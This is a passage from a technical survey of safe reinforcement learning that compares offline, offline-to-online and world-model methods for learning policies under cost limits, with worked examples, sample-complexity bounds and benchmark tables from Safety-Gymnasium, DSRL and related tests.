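| Worst-Case SAC | 270; 30.4% | 96; 25.5% | 0; 22.6% | 26; 22.7% |
| CVPO | 374; 31.7% | 92; 23.4% | 25; 21.4% | 51; 20.5% |
| CUP | 433; 31.9% | 117; 22.6% | 59; 20.9% | 96; 19.5% |
| SAC with PID control | 368; 32.3% | 105; 25.8% | 30; 23.1% | 58; 23.1% |
| CAL | 656; 30.6% | 373; 23.0% | 209; 18.2% | 226; 17.3% |

CAL had the highest payments every week and the lowest violation rate in the last two weeks, but we can't tell how many times larger its payments were than those of the other methods. Worst-Case SAC has a violation rate for week 3 even though its payments that week are exactly zero, so the normalisation probably subtracts a baseline. If so, the payments can be compared by difference but not by ratio.

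The violation rate never fell below 17 per cent for any method, partly because the constraint starts out violated: revenue has to accumulate before an advertiser can reach its target. But Wu and colleagues expected CAL to stay within the constraint as it approached the best policy, and its first-week violation rate of 30.6 per cent was almost the same as the other methods'.

Violations then fell for every method, by 8 to 13 percentage points over the four weeks. Better policies may explain some of this, but payments also fell sharply for all five methods, so market conditions may have changed too. CAL's violation rate fell by 13.3 points and CUP's by 12.4, so CAL's cautious cost estimates could explain little of its improvement. CAL's stronger result is that it kept payments higher without violating the target more often than CUP.

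## Can a safe policy be learned from stored trajectories alone?

Several methods can learn a policy that meets its cost limit on most benchmark tasks without further interaction, if the stored data contain enough safe and rewarding behaviour. Proving that such a policy is safe before running it usually takes far more data than learning it did.

Offline safe reinforcement learning learns a constrained policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. The data might be logs of human drivers or of an older robot controller. Training on these logs causes no harm beyond any that occurred while they were recorded.

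### Errors that nothing corrects

A method with a replay buffer also learns from old data, but its robot eventually tries the actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the new transitions correct the critic. Offline training has no new transitions, so another million updates on the same data would not reveal the true cost of an untried action, and bootstrapping would keep passing the critic's low prediction to earlier states.

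Offline learning also removes a safeguard on the Lagrange multiplier λ. An offline method cannot measure cost in new episodes, so it has to set λ from cost estimates.

### How well do the data cover the best policy?

The difficulty of an offline problem depends on how often the dataset contains the behaviour the agent should learn. Theorists measure this with the single-policy concentrability coefficient, C*. For each state-action pair, they divide the pair's share of the best policy's visits by its share of the dataset. C* is essentially the largest of these ratios.

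Suppose a robot chooses once between driving through a hazard and taking a detour, and the best policy within the cost limit always takes the detour. If half of the recorded decisions are detours, C* is 1/0.5 = 2. If only 5 per cent are, C* is 20. If none are, C* is infinite, and no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy.

If 95 per cent of the records are detours, C* is only 1.05, although the dataset contains few drives through the hazard. Older theory often required full coverage, which means a bounded ratio for every possible policy. That includes the policy that always drives through the hazard, whose ratio is 20. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Efficient*, call this requirement unacceptable for safety problems because the dataset would have to include every dangerous state and action.

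### The least data any algorithm needs

Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, proved a lower bound for problems with finitely many states and actions. Ignoring constants, an algorithm needs at least

N × C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples to come within ε of the best discounted reward on the hardest problems. With fewer, there is always some problem on which it falls short in reward or violates the constraints substantially.

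N is the number of states plus the number of constraints, or the number of state-action pairs if that is smaller. N includes the constraints because the best policy may have to randomise between actions, though with one constraint it needs to do so in at most one state. For 1,000 states with five actions each, one constraint, γ = 0.99, C* = 2 and ε = 5, the expression gives about 80 million samples. At C* = 20, it gives about 800 million.

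Chen and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Deviation-controlled Primal-Dual Learning (DPDL), that nearly matches this bound. It represents a policy by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, since both reward and cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. DPDL first counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. It then uses one stored transition at a time to update the frequencies, λ, and a set of state values that make the frequencies consistent with the environment's transitions. It always keeps each pair's frequency at or below ψ times that pair's share of the data, where ψ is a guess at C*. In each state, the final policy picks actions in proportion to their frequencies.

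The cap stops the policy from relying on pairs with almost no data, but setting it too low can be harmful. In the example with 5 per cent detours, ψ = 10 would let the robot take the detour at most half the time. Chen and colleagues therefore propose starting with a small ψ and doubling it until the result passes a consistency and safety check and the reward stops improving.

DPDL also enforces a slightly stricter limit than the real one. With enough data, its policy then meets the real limit with high probability. This requires Slater's condition, which holds when some policy meets the limit with a margin, and the researchers prove that no algorithm can guarantee zero violation without it. DPDL needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the lower bound, which is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes independent samples. For data from one continuous trajectory, the number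 of samples needed grows with the square of the mixing time, which is how many steps it takes for the starting state to have little effect on the current one. A mixing time of 100 steps would multiply the number of samples by 10,000.

### Larger problems under partial coverage

A table of states doesn't work for a robot with continuous sensors. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a learned function that predicts the ratio between the policy's frequencies and the data's. Their method also requires only that the data cover the best policy. Its errors in reward and cost shrink in proportion to 1/((1 − γ)√n), where n is the number of samples.

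They present this as an improvement on DPDL by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). However, they measure reward and cost as averages per step, whereas Chen and colleagues use discounted totals, which are larger by that factor. On a common scale, the two results depend on γ in the same way. The newer result scales worse with coverage, because the number of samples grows with the square of the largest allowed ratio instead of in proportion to C*. It does improve on DPDL by applying to large state spaces.

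The two methods also treat the limit differently. Zhang and colleagues loosen it slightly to allow for sampling error. Their bound therefore allows a violation that halves each time the dataset quadruples but never reaches zero. They also assume that the function class contains the true ratio, which nobody can confirm from the dataset.

### Estimating cost before deployment

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) used fitted Q evaluation to estimate a candidate policy's cost from stored transitions before running it. The method starts with a cost critic that predicts zero everywhere. Each round computes a target for every stored transition, as in SAC-Lag's cost critic, with the candidate policy choosing the next action, and then fits a new critic to all the targets. After k rounds, the critic predicts the discounted cost of the next k steps. At γ = 0.99, discounting makes costs beyond 500 steps almost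 irrelevant, so further rounds barely change the predictions. The policy's estimated cost is the average prediction over the starting states.

Because the candidate policy stays fixed, it cannot keep moving towards actions with low predicted cost the way SAC-Lag's policy does. But the cost estimate can still be too low if the same data was used to choose the policy, so evaluation works better on trajectories that were not used for learning.

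Le and colleagues built a full algorithm around this step. It learns a policy for the current λ, evaluates the policy's cost and then adjusts λ. Its guarantee requires full coverage, and Zhang and colleagues list its error bound as proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁵√n). At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is 10 billion, so the guarantee has little practical value over long horizons.

Importance weighting can supply a bound instead of a single estimate. With probability 1 − δ, a simple version gives

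J_c(π) ≤ (average weighted cost) + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is now the number of trajectories and b is the largest weighted cost that one of them could have. In the third section's example, 100 episodes with weights of 0.5 and 3 gave an estimated cost of 4. A drive through the hazard has a weighted cost of 5 and a detour has 0, so b is 5. At 95 per cent confidence the bound is 4.6, which is too high to certify the policy for a limit of 4.5. If the average stayed at 4, 150 episodes would be enough.

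Long episodes need far more data. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps and a cost of up to 1,000, and the developer wants to certify a limit of 25 when the estimate is 20. Even with fresh data, which need no weights, the formula requires about 60,000 episodes. A bound that also uses the measured spread of the costs requires about 2,200 if their standard deviation is 20. With old data, the weights multiply, and if each step's weight can reach 1.1, the product over an episode can reach 10⁴¹. A tighter bound (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reduces the influence of such extreme values but does not remove the variance of the weights. Certifying a policy this way is realistic mainly when episodes are short or the policy is very close to the one that collected the data.

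A certificate also covers only the average cost of one fixed policy in the environment that produced the data. A developer who keeps testing policies on the same data until one passes has more than a 5 per cent chance of approving an unsafe one.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), by Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2022), counters the critic's most dangerous errors by raising the predicted cost of actions that the dataset doesn't contain. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code and reconstructs it from the code and the state. CPQ treats actions that fit this model badly as unfamiliar and raises their predicted cost, while fitting the critic to recorded actions in the usual way.

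Suppose the limit on discounted cost is 2.5. A recorded detour has a predicted cost of 2.0. Driving through a narrow gap has a predicted cost of 1.0, but only because no robot has ever tried it. CPQ might raise the second prediction to 4. The reward critic then excludes future reward that depends on any action with a predicted cost over the limit, and the policy maximises reward only over the remaining actions, so it would keep to the detour.

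If the penalty is too strong, almost no actions remain, and the agent has no future reward to pursue. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) is similar but requires the average prediction for unsafe and unfamiliar actions to reach a set threshold. It also lowers their predicted reward.

### Reweighting the recorded behaviour

COptiDICE, by Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), searches for the best reweighting of the behaviour already in the dataset. It learns a weight for each state-action pair, equal to the pair's frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency in the data. Unlike per-action weights, these ratios don't have to be multiplied together over an episode.

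COptiDICE first finds weights for the recorded actions that give a high average reward and keep the average cost within the limit. The weights must also be consistent with the environment's transitions and not too far from 1. It then trains the policy to imitate each action in proportion to its weight. For example, suppose a car drives through a hazard at a cost of 10 in half of the recorded actions and takes a detour at no cost in the other half. If the limit is 4, weights of 0.8 for the hazard and 1.2 for the detour bring the average cost down to 4.

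No critic has to evaluate actions that don't appear in the stored trajectories, but the result still depends on accurate weights and a network that can reproduce the reweighted behaviour.

### Labelling whole trajectories

CPQ and COptiDICE both have to break an episode's cost limit down into per-step quantities. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025; first released in December 2024) introduces TraC, which avoids this by comparing the recorded cost of each whole trajectory with the limit. TraC therefore needs no cost critic or discounted limit.

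TraC first copies the behaviour in the whole dataset into a reference policy, π_ref. It then sorts the trajectories into two sets. The desirable set contains the safe trajectories with the highest rewards, either the top half or the top quarter depending on the benchmark. The undesirable set contains every trajectory over the limit and, in Safety-Gymnasium, the lower half of the safe ones. Each trajectory gets a score,

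ψ = α × sum of γᵗ log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)),

and a sigmoid function converts the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable. Training changes the policy until these probabilities match the labels.

If α = 0.2 and a policy makes each of 50 recorded actions 10 per cent more likely than the reference policy does, the trajectory's predicted probability of being desirable rises from 50 per cent to about 72 per cent, ignoring the discount. The trajectory affects training less as this probability approaches the correct label. This matters for undesirable trajectories because minimising the log-probability of their actions alone has no end point and makes training unstable.

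### What TraC achieved

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on the 38 tasks of DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a standard collection of stored trajectories. The tasks include 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has shorter episodes, and nine driving tasks from MetaDrive. The researchers trained each method for three cost limits with three random seeds. The table shows reward, scaled by the lowest and highest returns in each dataset, then cost as a multiple of the limit. BC-All imitates the entire dataset, and BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories within the limit. CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer) is a sequence model that takes a target reward and cost as inputs.

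| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46; 3.03 | 0.64; 3.36 | 0.42; 2.06 | 7 of 38 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34; 0.75 | 0.52; 0.82 | 0.18; 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| CPQ | 0.27; 2.79 | 0.33; 1.12 | −0.06; 0.06 | 20 of 38 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37; 2.65 | 0.55; 2.55 | 0.58; 2.77 | 8 of 38 |
| CDT | 0.54; 1.06 | 0.68; 1.04 | 0.42; 0.80 | 21 of 38 |
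| TraC | 0.40; 0.92 | 0.61; 0.52 | 0.53; 0.55 | 34 of 38 |

BC-Safe, which deletes the unsafe trajectories and imitates the rest, meets the cost limit on 31 tasks, far more than CPQ or COptiDICE. TraC meets it on three more, but its main advantage over BC-Safe is higher reward, which nearly triples in the driving tasks.

CPQ was too conservative on some tasks and unsafe on others. In MetaDrive, it had almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory, which is what an excessive penalty would produce. On the Car robot's harder button task, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on every driving task.

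TraC exceeded the cost limit on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which its average cost there does not show. Its cost was 1.9 to 3.2 times the limit on the swimmer, HalfCheetah and both of the Car robot's circle tasks. TraC also depends on the reference policy. Without the initial imitation stage, its average reward in Bullet-Safety-Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and its cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

Labels based on a single outcome can also mislead when luck affects the cost. In the maze from the previous section, the short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. If the guard appears 30 per cent of the time, the short route has an average cost of 7.4, over a limit of 5. But the filter keeps the 70 per cent of short trips that met no guard. If the dataset contains both routes equally often, a policy that imitates the remaining trips will take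 the short route 41 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 5.4. TraC also learns from the trips that met a guard, which pushes its policy away from the short route, but its ranking by reward may further favour the short trips that met none.

The method in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, labels trajectories in a similar way but isn't offline. It starts from a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian, then collects new trajectories in every iteration and adds them to sets of good and bad examples. A classifier learns to recognise behaviour typical of the bad set, and the policy is trained to avoid it. On six Safety Gym tasks, the method met the cost limit with higher rewards than CPO, FOCOPS, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian. Hoang and colleagues also tried plain imitation on two tasks. Copying only good trajectories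 broke the limit, and a version that also used bad ones was either unsafe or earned little reward. The full method relied on 10 to 30 million steps of earlier training, so its success doesn't show that labelling reduces the need for interaction.

### Searching within safe actions

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LSPC, a method that first learns what safe behaviour looks like in the data and then searches for reward only within that behaviour.

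LSPC-O first trains critics for reward and cost using only recorded actions, so no training target depends on an action missing from the data. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) then learns to reconstruct the recorded actions from latent codes, giving more weight to actions with a low cost for their state. Codes near zero produce typical safe actions, while codes further out produce more unusual ones. A final network chooses the code with the highest expected reward within a fixed distance of zero, and this distance controls how cautious the policy is.

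The cost critic still determines which actions count as safe. Koirala and colleagues fit the cost value of a state with an asymmetric loss that they say discourages underestimation. As written, however, the formula pulls the value towards the lower-cost recorded actions. If two equally common actions have costs of 1 and 5 and the asymmetry is set to 0.9, the value is 1.4 instead of the average of 3. The value is therefore closer to the cost of acting carefully from that state onwards than to the cost of what the old policies did.

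LSPC-O stayed within the cost limit on all 28 DSRL tasks in its main comparison. That comparison leaves out ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including the two circle tasks on which TraC failed. On the 11 Safety-Gymnasium tasks that both papers report, LSPC-O and TraC have the same average reward, 0.40, but LSPC-O's average cost is 0.27 times the limit and TraC's is 0.89 times. LSPC-O is also better than TraC in MetaDrive, with a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.29. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, TraC has a higher reward (0.61 against 0.54) but also a higher cost.

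LSPC doesn't use the cost limit in training, so its policy is the same whether the limit is strict or lenient. TraC needs new labels and retraining for each limit, but its policy can use more of the allowed cost. Koirala and colleagues also prove a bound on the constraint violation, but with KL divergences of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows a discounted cost about 28 times the largest possible.

### Newer methods

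No result from 2025 or 2026 clearly replaces these two on the same tasks. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names an older method, FISOR, as the state of the art for strict limits. FISOR is designed to avoid violations altogether, and it met the limit on all 28 tasks in LSPC's comparison, but its average reward in MetaDrive was half of LSPC-O's.

Some recent research aims to learn with fewer labels. *DexDICE* (2026) trains without recorded rewards or costs, using ten high-reward trajectories, ten safe ones and an unlabelled dataset. It met the cost limit on 31 of 38 DSRL tasks, but it used a revised version of the data, so the count isn't directly comparable with TraC's 34. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from a few trajectories that people have marked as unacceptable and a larger mixed set, all with high rewards. A cost model learns to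 give the marked trajectories a higher total cost, and a cost critic and a multiplier then use its output. This removes the need to write a cost function but brings back a critic that can underestimate costs.

### Fine-tuning with new data

An agent can also learn offline first and then continue in the environment. It learns from the stored data how to drive and avoid common hazards, so it doesn't have to repeat the early stage in which most policies exceed the cost limit. New interaction then only has to correct the remaining errors. Suppose an untrained robot needs 1,000 episodes at an average cost of 60 to reach a safe policy, while a pretrained one needs 200 at an average cost of 30. Pretraining reduces the total cost from 60,000 to 6,000.

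However, the first online updates can undo this advantage, because the agent's critics were trained only on the stored data. During offline training, penalties or imitation kept the policy close to recorded actions. Once these are dropped to allow exploration, the actor can follow the critics' predictions for actions outside the stored data, where those predictions are unreliable. The policy may then adopt a dangerous manoeuvre and go through hundreds more updates before the cost of the first full episode is known.

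A critic trained with CPQ's penalty has the opposite bias. It may predict a discounted cost of 6 for new behaviour whose true cost is 2. With a limit of 2.5, λ would keep rising even though the policy is safe, and the agent would stop exploring.

The Lagrange multiplier λ also transfers badly from offline to online training. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports that, on a task where a ball must roll in a circle, an offline method ended with a λ of about 1,500, while online SAC-Lag needed only about 0.65. An error of 0.01 in predicted cost counts as much as 15 units of reward when λ is 1,500, but less than 0.01 units when λ is 0.65. Starting online training with the wrong value can cause many constraint violations or stop the agent from learning.

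Updating λ from measured cost removes one of these problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) did this in ordinary online training, after finding that the cost critic's bias prevented the agent from learning safe policies. *RBGA* (2026), an offline-to-online method for robot hands, updates λ after completed episodes and keeps it between 0 and 5. It also trains its online cost critic separately from an auxiliary cost estimator, and delays learning until the replay buffer holds 500,000 transitions. The delay makes the first updates more reliable, but if the robot has to collect those transitions itself, it loses some of the savings in interaction that pretraining was meant to provide.

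## Can a learned model of the environment reduce the data needed?

A stored transition shows what happened after one action. To judge a different action, the methods described so far either use a critic's estimate or wait until the agent tries it. Another option is a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state, reward and cost from the current state and action. The agent fits the model to stored trajectories and then trains its policy on trajectories the model generates, where collisions do no harm. In several tests, this cut the real interaction needed by a factor of about ten or more. But agents still exceeded their cost limits while learning, and model errors can make a dangerous policy look safe.

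### LAMBDA step by step

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns from camera images. Its world model compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what the robot has seen, and predicts how this state changes after each action. A classifier predicts whether a state is unsafe. Unsafe steps are rare, so the classifier's training gives them extra weight.

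After each episode of 1,000 steps, LAMBDA makes 100 updates. Each update draws 32 stored sequences of 50 steps and fits the world model to them. LAMBDA then samples five versions of the model, whose weights differ where the data leave them uncertain. From every state in the batch, it runs the current policy for 15 steps inside each version, and critics estimate the reward and cost beyond those steps. This adds up to 12 million imagined steps per episode, or 12,000 for every real step.

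LAMBDA uses the highest of the five estimates for both reward and cost, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Like the upper bound in CAL, the highest cost estimate can raise λ when the average would lower it. The policy's objective has the same form as CAL's but uses imagined reward and cost, and its quadratic penalty slowly strengthens during training. The world model is differentiable, so the update can calculate how a slight change in steering would affect the predicted cost several steps later.

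Every term in this update except the limit comes from the model. LAMBDA doesn't adjust λ using the measured cost of real episodes.

### What LAMBDA's data bought

As et al. trained LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. The last column of the table shows the cost rate over all of training, multiplied by 1,000 steps.

| Task | Real steps | Reward | Test cost | Average cost per training episode |
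|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| Point robot, harder goal task | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car robot, goal | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| Point robot, push | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| Point robot, buttons | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| Doggo, goal | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA's final policies met the cost limit on all six tasks, but its average training episode exceeded the limit on five. LAMBDA also incurred slightly more cost per step than PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, so it reduces harm mainly by needing fewer steps. On the Point robot's goal task, the total training cost was about 34,000. The standard benchmark run of 10 million steps would incur about ten times that total at the same cost per step.

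After the same amount of training, LAMBDA earned on average 75 per cent of plain PPO's reward on the five tasks without Doggo, compared with 38 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian and 17 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO earned 98 per cent but exceeded the cost limit on every task. LAMBDA failed to learn the push task because the box hid the goal from its camera, but it solved the task when the researchers made the box partly transparent. The baselines didn't have this problem because objects didn't block their sensors.

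Using a learned model to reduce interaction takes a lot of computation. A million steps with the Point robot would last about 30 minutes in real time, but training took about 18 hours on one graphics processor.

### SafeDreamer and its successors

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar method on a newer world model, DreamerV3. One version trains a policy on 15-step imagined trajectories. Another plans before every action. It compares about 500 possible action sequences, refines the best ones over six rounds and executes only the first action of the result.

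After 2 million steps on five camera-based tasks, the version that trains a policy earned about the same reward as LAMBDA with 94.3 per cent less cost. Both methods had a cost limit of 2. Huang and colleagues didn't use a limit of zero for the planner because the model predicts a small cost even in completely safe states, so the planner might have rejected every plan. The quality of the model mattered, since the cost didn't fall when they removed the part of training that reconstructs the camera image.

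*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, which combines a policy with plans of only three steps. SPOWL executes the planned action if its critics predict at least as much reward as for the policy's own action and no more cost. Otherwise it follows the policy. The table gives reward, test cost and average cost per 1,000 training steps, in that order, for four methods after 5 million steps. CVPO and PPO-Lagrangian had a cost limit of 25, while the target for SPOWL and SafeDreamer was almost zero.

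| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | CVPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 26.9; 1.5; 13 | 12.0; 10.3; 16 | 15.3; 22.9; 30 | 14.5; 19.7; 36 |
| Point robot, harder goal task | 13.7; 4.8; 28 | 5.2; 0; 22 | 2.0; 22.6; 39 | 2.0; 33.7; 57 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0; 5.4; 27 | 0.1; 0.3; 16 | 10.1; 53.6; 36 | 3.7; 33.6; 39 |
| Car robot, goal | 31.3; 1.0; 11 | 6.6; 0; 13 | 20.2; 34.8; 28 | 18.4; 30.5; 35 |
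| Doggo, goal | 19.0; 0.3; 29 | 1.1; 0; 26 | 0; 0; 33 | 0; 21.8; 38 |

Unlike LAMBDA, SPOWL had a lower cost per training step than the model-free methods. On the Point robot's goal task, its total training cost was about 67,000, less than half CVPO's 148,000. Its policies were still far more dangerous during training than at the end, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training.

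SafeDreamer did much worse here than in its own paper, where it matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 on the Point robot's goal task with near-zero cost. That result used camera images, while Latyshev and colleagues gave every method numerical sensor readings. Part of SPOWL's lead may therefore reflect the choice of input.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) uses a learned world model to train teams of agents under cost constraints. It tests its method, CA-MAMBA, on StarCraft battles, where the cost is mainly the number of units lost. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both model-free baselines in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and cost limit. The stronger baseline, a multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian, typically needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to match CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate. But CA-MAMBA met only 5 of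 the 12 limits that allowed some losses, and none of those that allowed no losses. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends constrained training in a world model to vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and written instructions.

### How model error becomes cost error

Suppose a model predicts, at every step, that the robot moves 1 cm further from a hazard than it really does. The predicted position is off by 3 cm after 3 steps and by 15 cm after 15. A 15-step path that appears to clear the hazard by 10 cm would take the robot 5 cm into it. Even a perfect cost predictor can miss the collision, because it evaluates the predicted position rather than the true one.

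Errors can grow faster than this because each prediction is the input to the next. If every step also increases the existing error by 10 per cent, the total error is 3.3 cm after 3 steps and about 32 cm after 15.

Training then makes these errors matter more because it favours whole imagined trajectories whose danger the model misses, through the same selection effect that lowers a cost critic's estimates. Random noise is less of a problem. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) showed that zero-mean reward noise doesn't bias the policy gradient, and that using more imagined trajectories reduces the variance the noise adds. But more trajectories don't remove a systematic error like the one in the hazard example.

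Shmueli and Shperberg proved a bound on the difference between real and imagined discounted cost over H steps:

difference ≤ ε_c × (sum of γᵗ) + c_max × ε_P × (sum of tγᵗ), for t from 0 to H − 1.

Here ε_c is the error in predicted cost per step, c_max is the largest possible cost of a step, and ε_P is the average total variation distance between the real and predicted next states. Suppose costs are 0 or 1, the cost predictor is exact, γ is 0.99 and ε_P is 0.01. The cost error can then reach 0.03 over 3 steps and 0.83 over 14. A policy at the usual cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps incurs about 0.07 over 3 steps and 0.33 over 14, so the possible error is under half the allowed cost at 3 steps but two and a half times the allowed cost at 14.

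The bound can't certify a policy in practice, because Shmueli and Shperberg couldn't obtain a useful value of ε_P from their data. Instead, they directly measured the difference between predicted and actual cost. In 17 of 18 training runs, the model underestimated the cost the agents incurred. The shortfall was 33 per cent in one StarCraft battle and 35 per cent on a HalfCheetah task. In the StarCraft battle, the cost predictor's error on stored data was below 1 per cent, so wrong predictions of the next state probably caused most of the shortfall.

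If λ depends on imagined cost, a 33 per cent shortfall means a policy with an apparent cost of 25 has a real cost of about 37. CA-MAMBA therefore updates λ from the cost of real episodes. In the StarCraft battle, it lost an average of 2.05 units, compared with 2.49 when λ depended on imagined cost, at the same win rate. Each figure comes from three runs and the ranges overlap, so the theoretical argument for using real cost is stronger than the experimental evidence.

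### Do ensembles, pessimism and short rollouts help?

Comparing several models, either trained from different starting weights or sampled as in LAMBDA, can reveal errors where their predictions differ. LAMBDA uses the same sampled model throughout an imagined trajectory, so small differences between models can build up and become visible by step 15. But as with CAL's critics, the comparison cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as a drift of 1 cm per step in the same direction. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites evidence that uncertainty estimates in model-based learning can be inaccurate enough to harm performance.

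The right amount of pessimism about cost depends on the method. Pessimism helped LAMBDA. When As and colleagues averaged the five versions' estimates instead of taking the highest ones, the policies were generally less safe and earned less reward, although this change also removed the optimism about reward. SPOWL worked best when its critics' training targets used the average cost estimate. Using the highest, most pessimistic estimate made the critics overestimate cost and worsened the policies, and using the lowest caused dangerous violations.

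Pessimism can also help guarantee safety during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a policy already known to be safe. During each real episode, the agent tracks the cost so far and uses a pessimistic estimate of the safe policy's future cost to decide when that policy should take over. Riskier exploration happens inside the model. Under the paper's assumptions, every training episode meets the cost limit with high probability, but this requires a safe initial policy and an estimate that doesn't understate its future cost.

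Short rollouts limit the build-up of model errors, but a critic must then estimate all cost after the rollout ends. Latyshev and colleagues tested three-step plans that counted only the costs predicted within those steps, without the critic. The agent could detect danger too late, and preventing this required a cost limit so strict that reward fell sharply. Including the critic brings its errors into the plan, so a shorter rollout reduces model error but relies more on the critic.

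### Learning from data without violations

None of these precautions helps much if the data contain no examples of harm. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop, so at 0.5 metres from the wall it can no longer brake in time. If a human operator always intervenes at this point, every recorded state has a cost of zero. A cost critic trained on these records would learn to predict zero everywhere, even for a policy that keeps driving.

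In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call such states safe but infeasible, meaning that the robot has not yet violated the constraint but can no longer avoid doing so. Data from a safe policy may not show where these states begin, because the data do not include the dangerous outcome.

The PROCO method gets the missing information from a written description of the constraint. A large language model (LLM), instructed to treat states close to a violation as unsafe too, turns the description into a cost function. PROCO then tests the function on up to 100 known unsafe examples and on the safe data. The function must flag every unsafe example and a reasonable share of the safe data. If it fails, the LLM tries again with feedback.

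The method then fits an ensemble of models to the safe data and runs short imagined trajectories from stored states, adding noise to the actions. It keeps the trajectories that reach a state the cost function calls unsafe. From these, it learns a value function

V_h(s) = the smallest value, over all policies, of the worst h reached from s onwards,

where h is positive in an unsafe state and zero or negative elsewhere. If V_h is positive, no policy can avoid a violation. During training, PROCO uses the most dangerous next state that any model in the ensemble predicts.

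The wider definition of "unsafe" also shortens the rollouts. In the wall example, with steps of 0.02 seconds and full braking, the robot hits the wall after 15 steps. If the cost function counts every position within 0.3 metres of the wall as unsafe, the model has to predict only 6 steps to reach an unsafe state.

Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium datasets and added PROCO to three existing offline methods. They aimed for zero cost but counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode.

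| Method | Average reward | Average cost per episode | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the safe data | 0.36 | 44 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 107 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 50 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 7 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 70 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 14 | 8 of 17 |

Imitating only safe data failed on every task, although BC-Safe did well in the earlier offline comparison. BC-Safe left out every trajectory that exceeded the limit, whereas these datasets left out the violations but kept the behaviour that led to them, including states from which a violation was hard or impossible to avoid.

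PROCO greatly reduced cost but also cut reward by half to three-quarters. On some tasks the reward was close to zero, so the policies may be safe partly because they do very little. The 100 unsafe examples also mattered, because the policies were much less safe without the checks against known data. An application with no recorded violations would need another way to check the cost function.

The tests also support using short rollouts where the environment is hard to predict. Longer rollouts made little difference on the speed tasks, where the models were fairly accurate, but reduced safety on the navigation tasks. When Xue and colleagues restored all the unsafe data, FISOR could learn where danger begins without PROCO, and adding PROCO improved safety but lowered reward somewhat.

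## How much interaction does reuse save, and when is fresh data better?

Methods that reuse old data usually earn more reward than on-policy methods in the same number of environment steps, and on navigation tasks they can earn two to five times as much. Fresh data are better when simulation is fast and inexpensive to run, or when every stage of data collection has to respect the cost limit. In theory, guaranteeing zero violation can multiply the amount of data needed by a thousand or more.

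### The same number of steps

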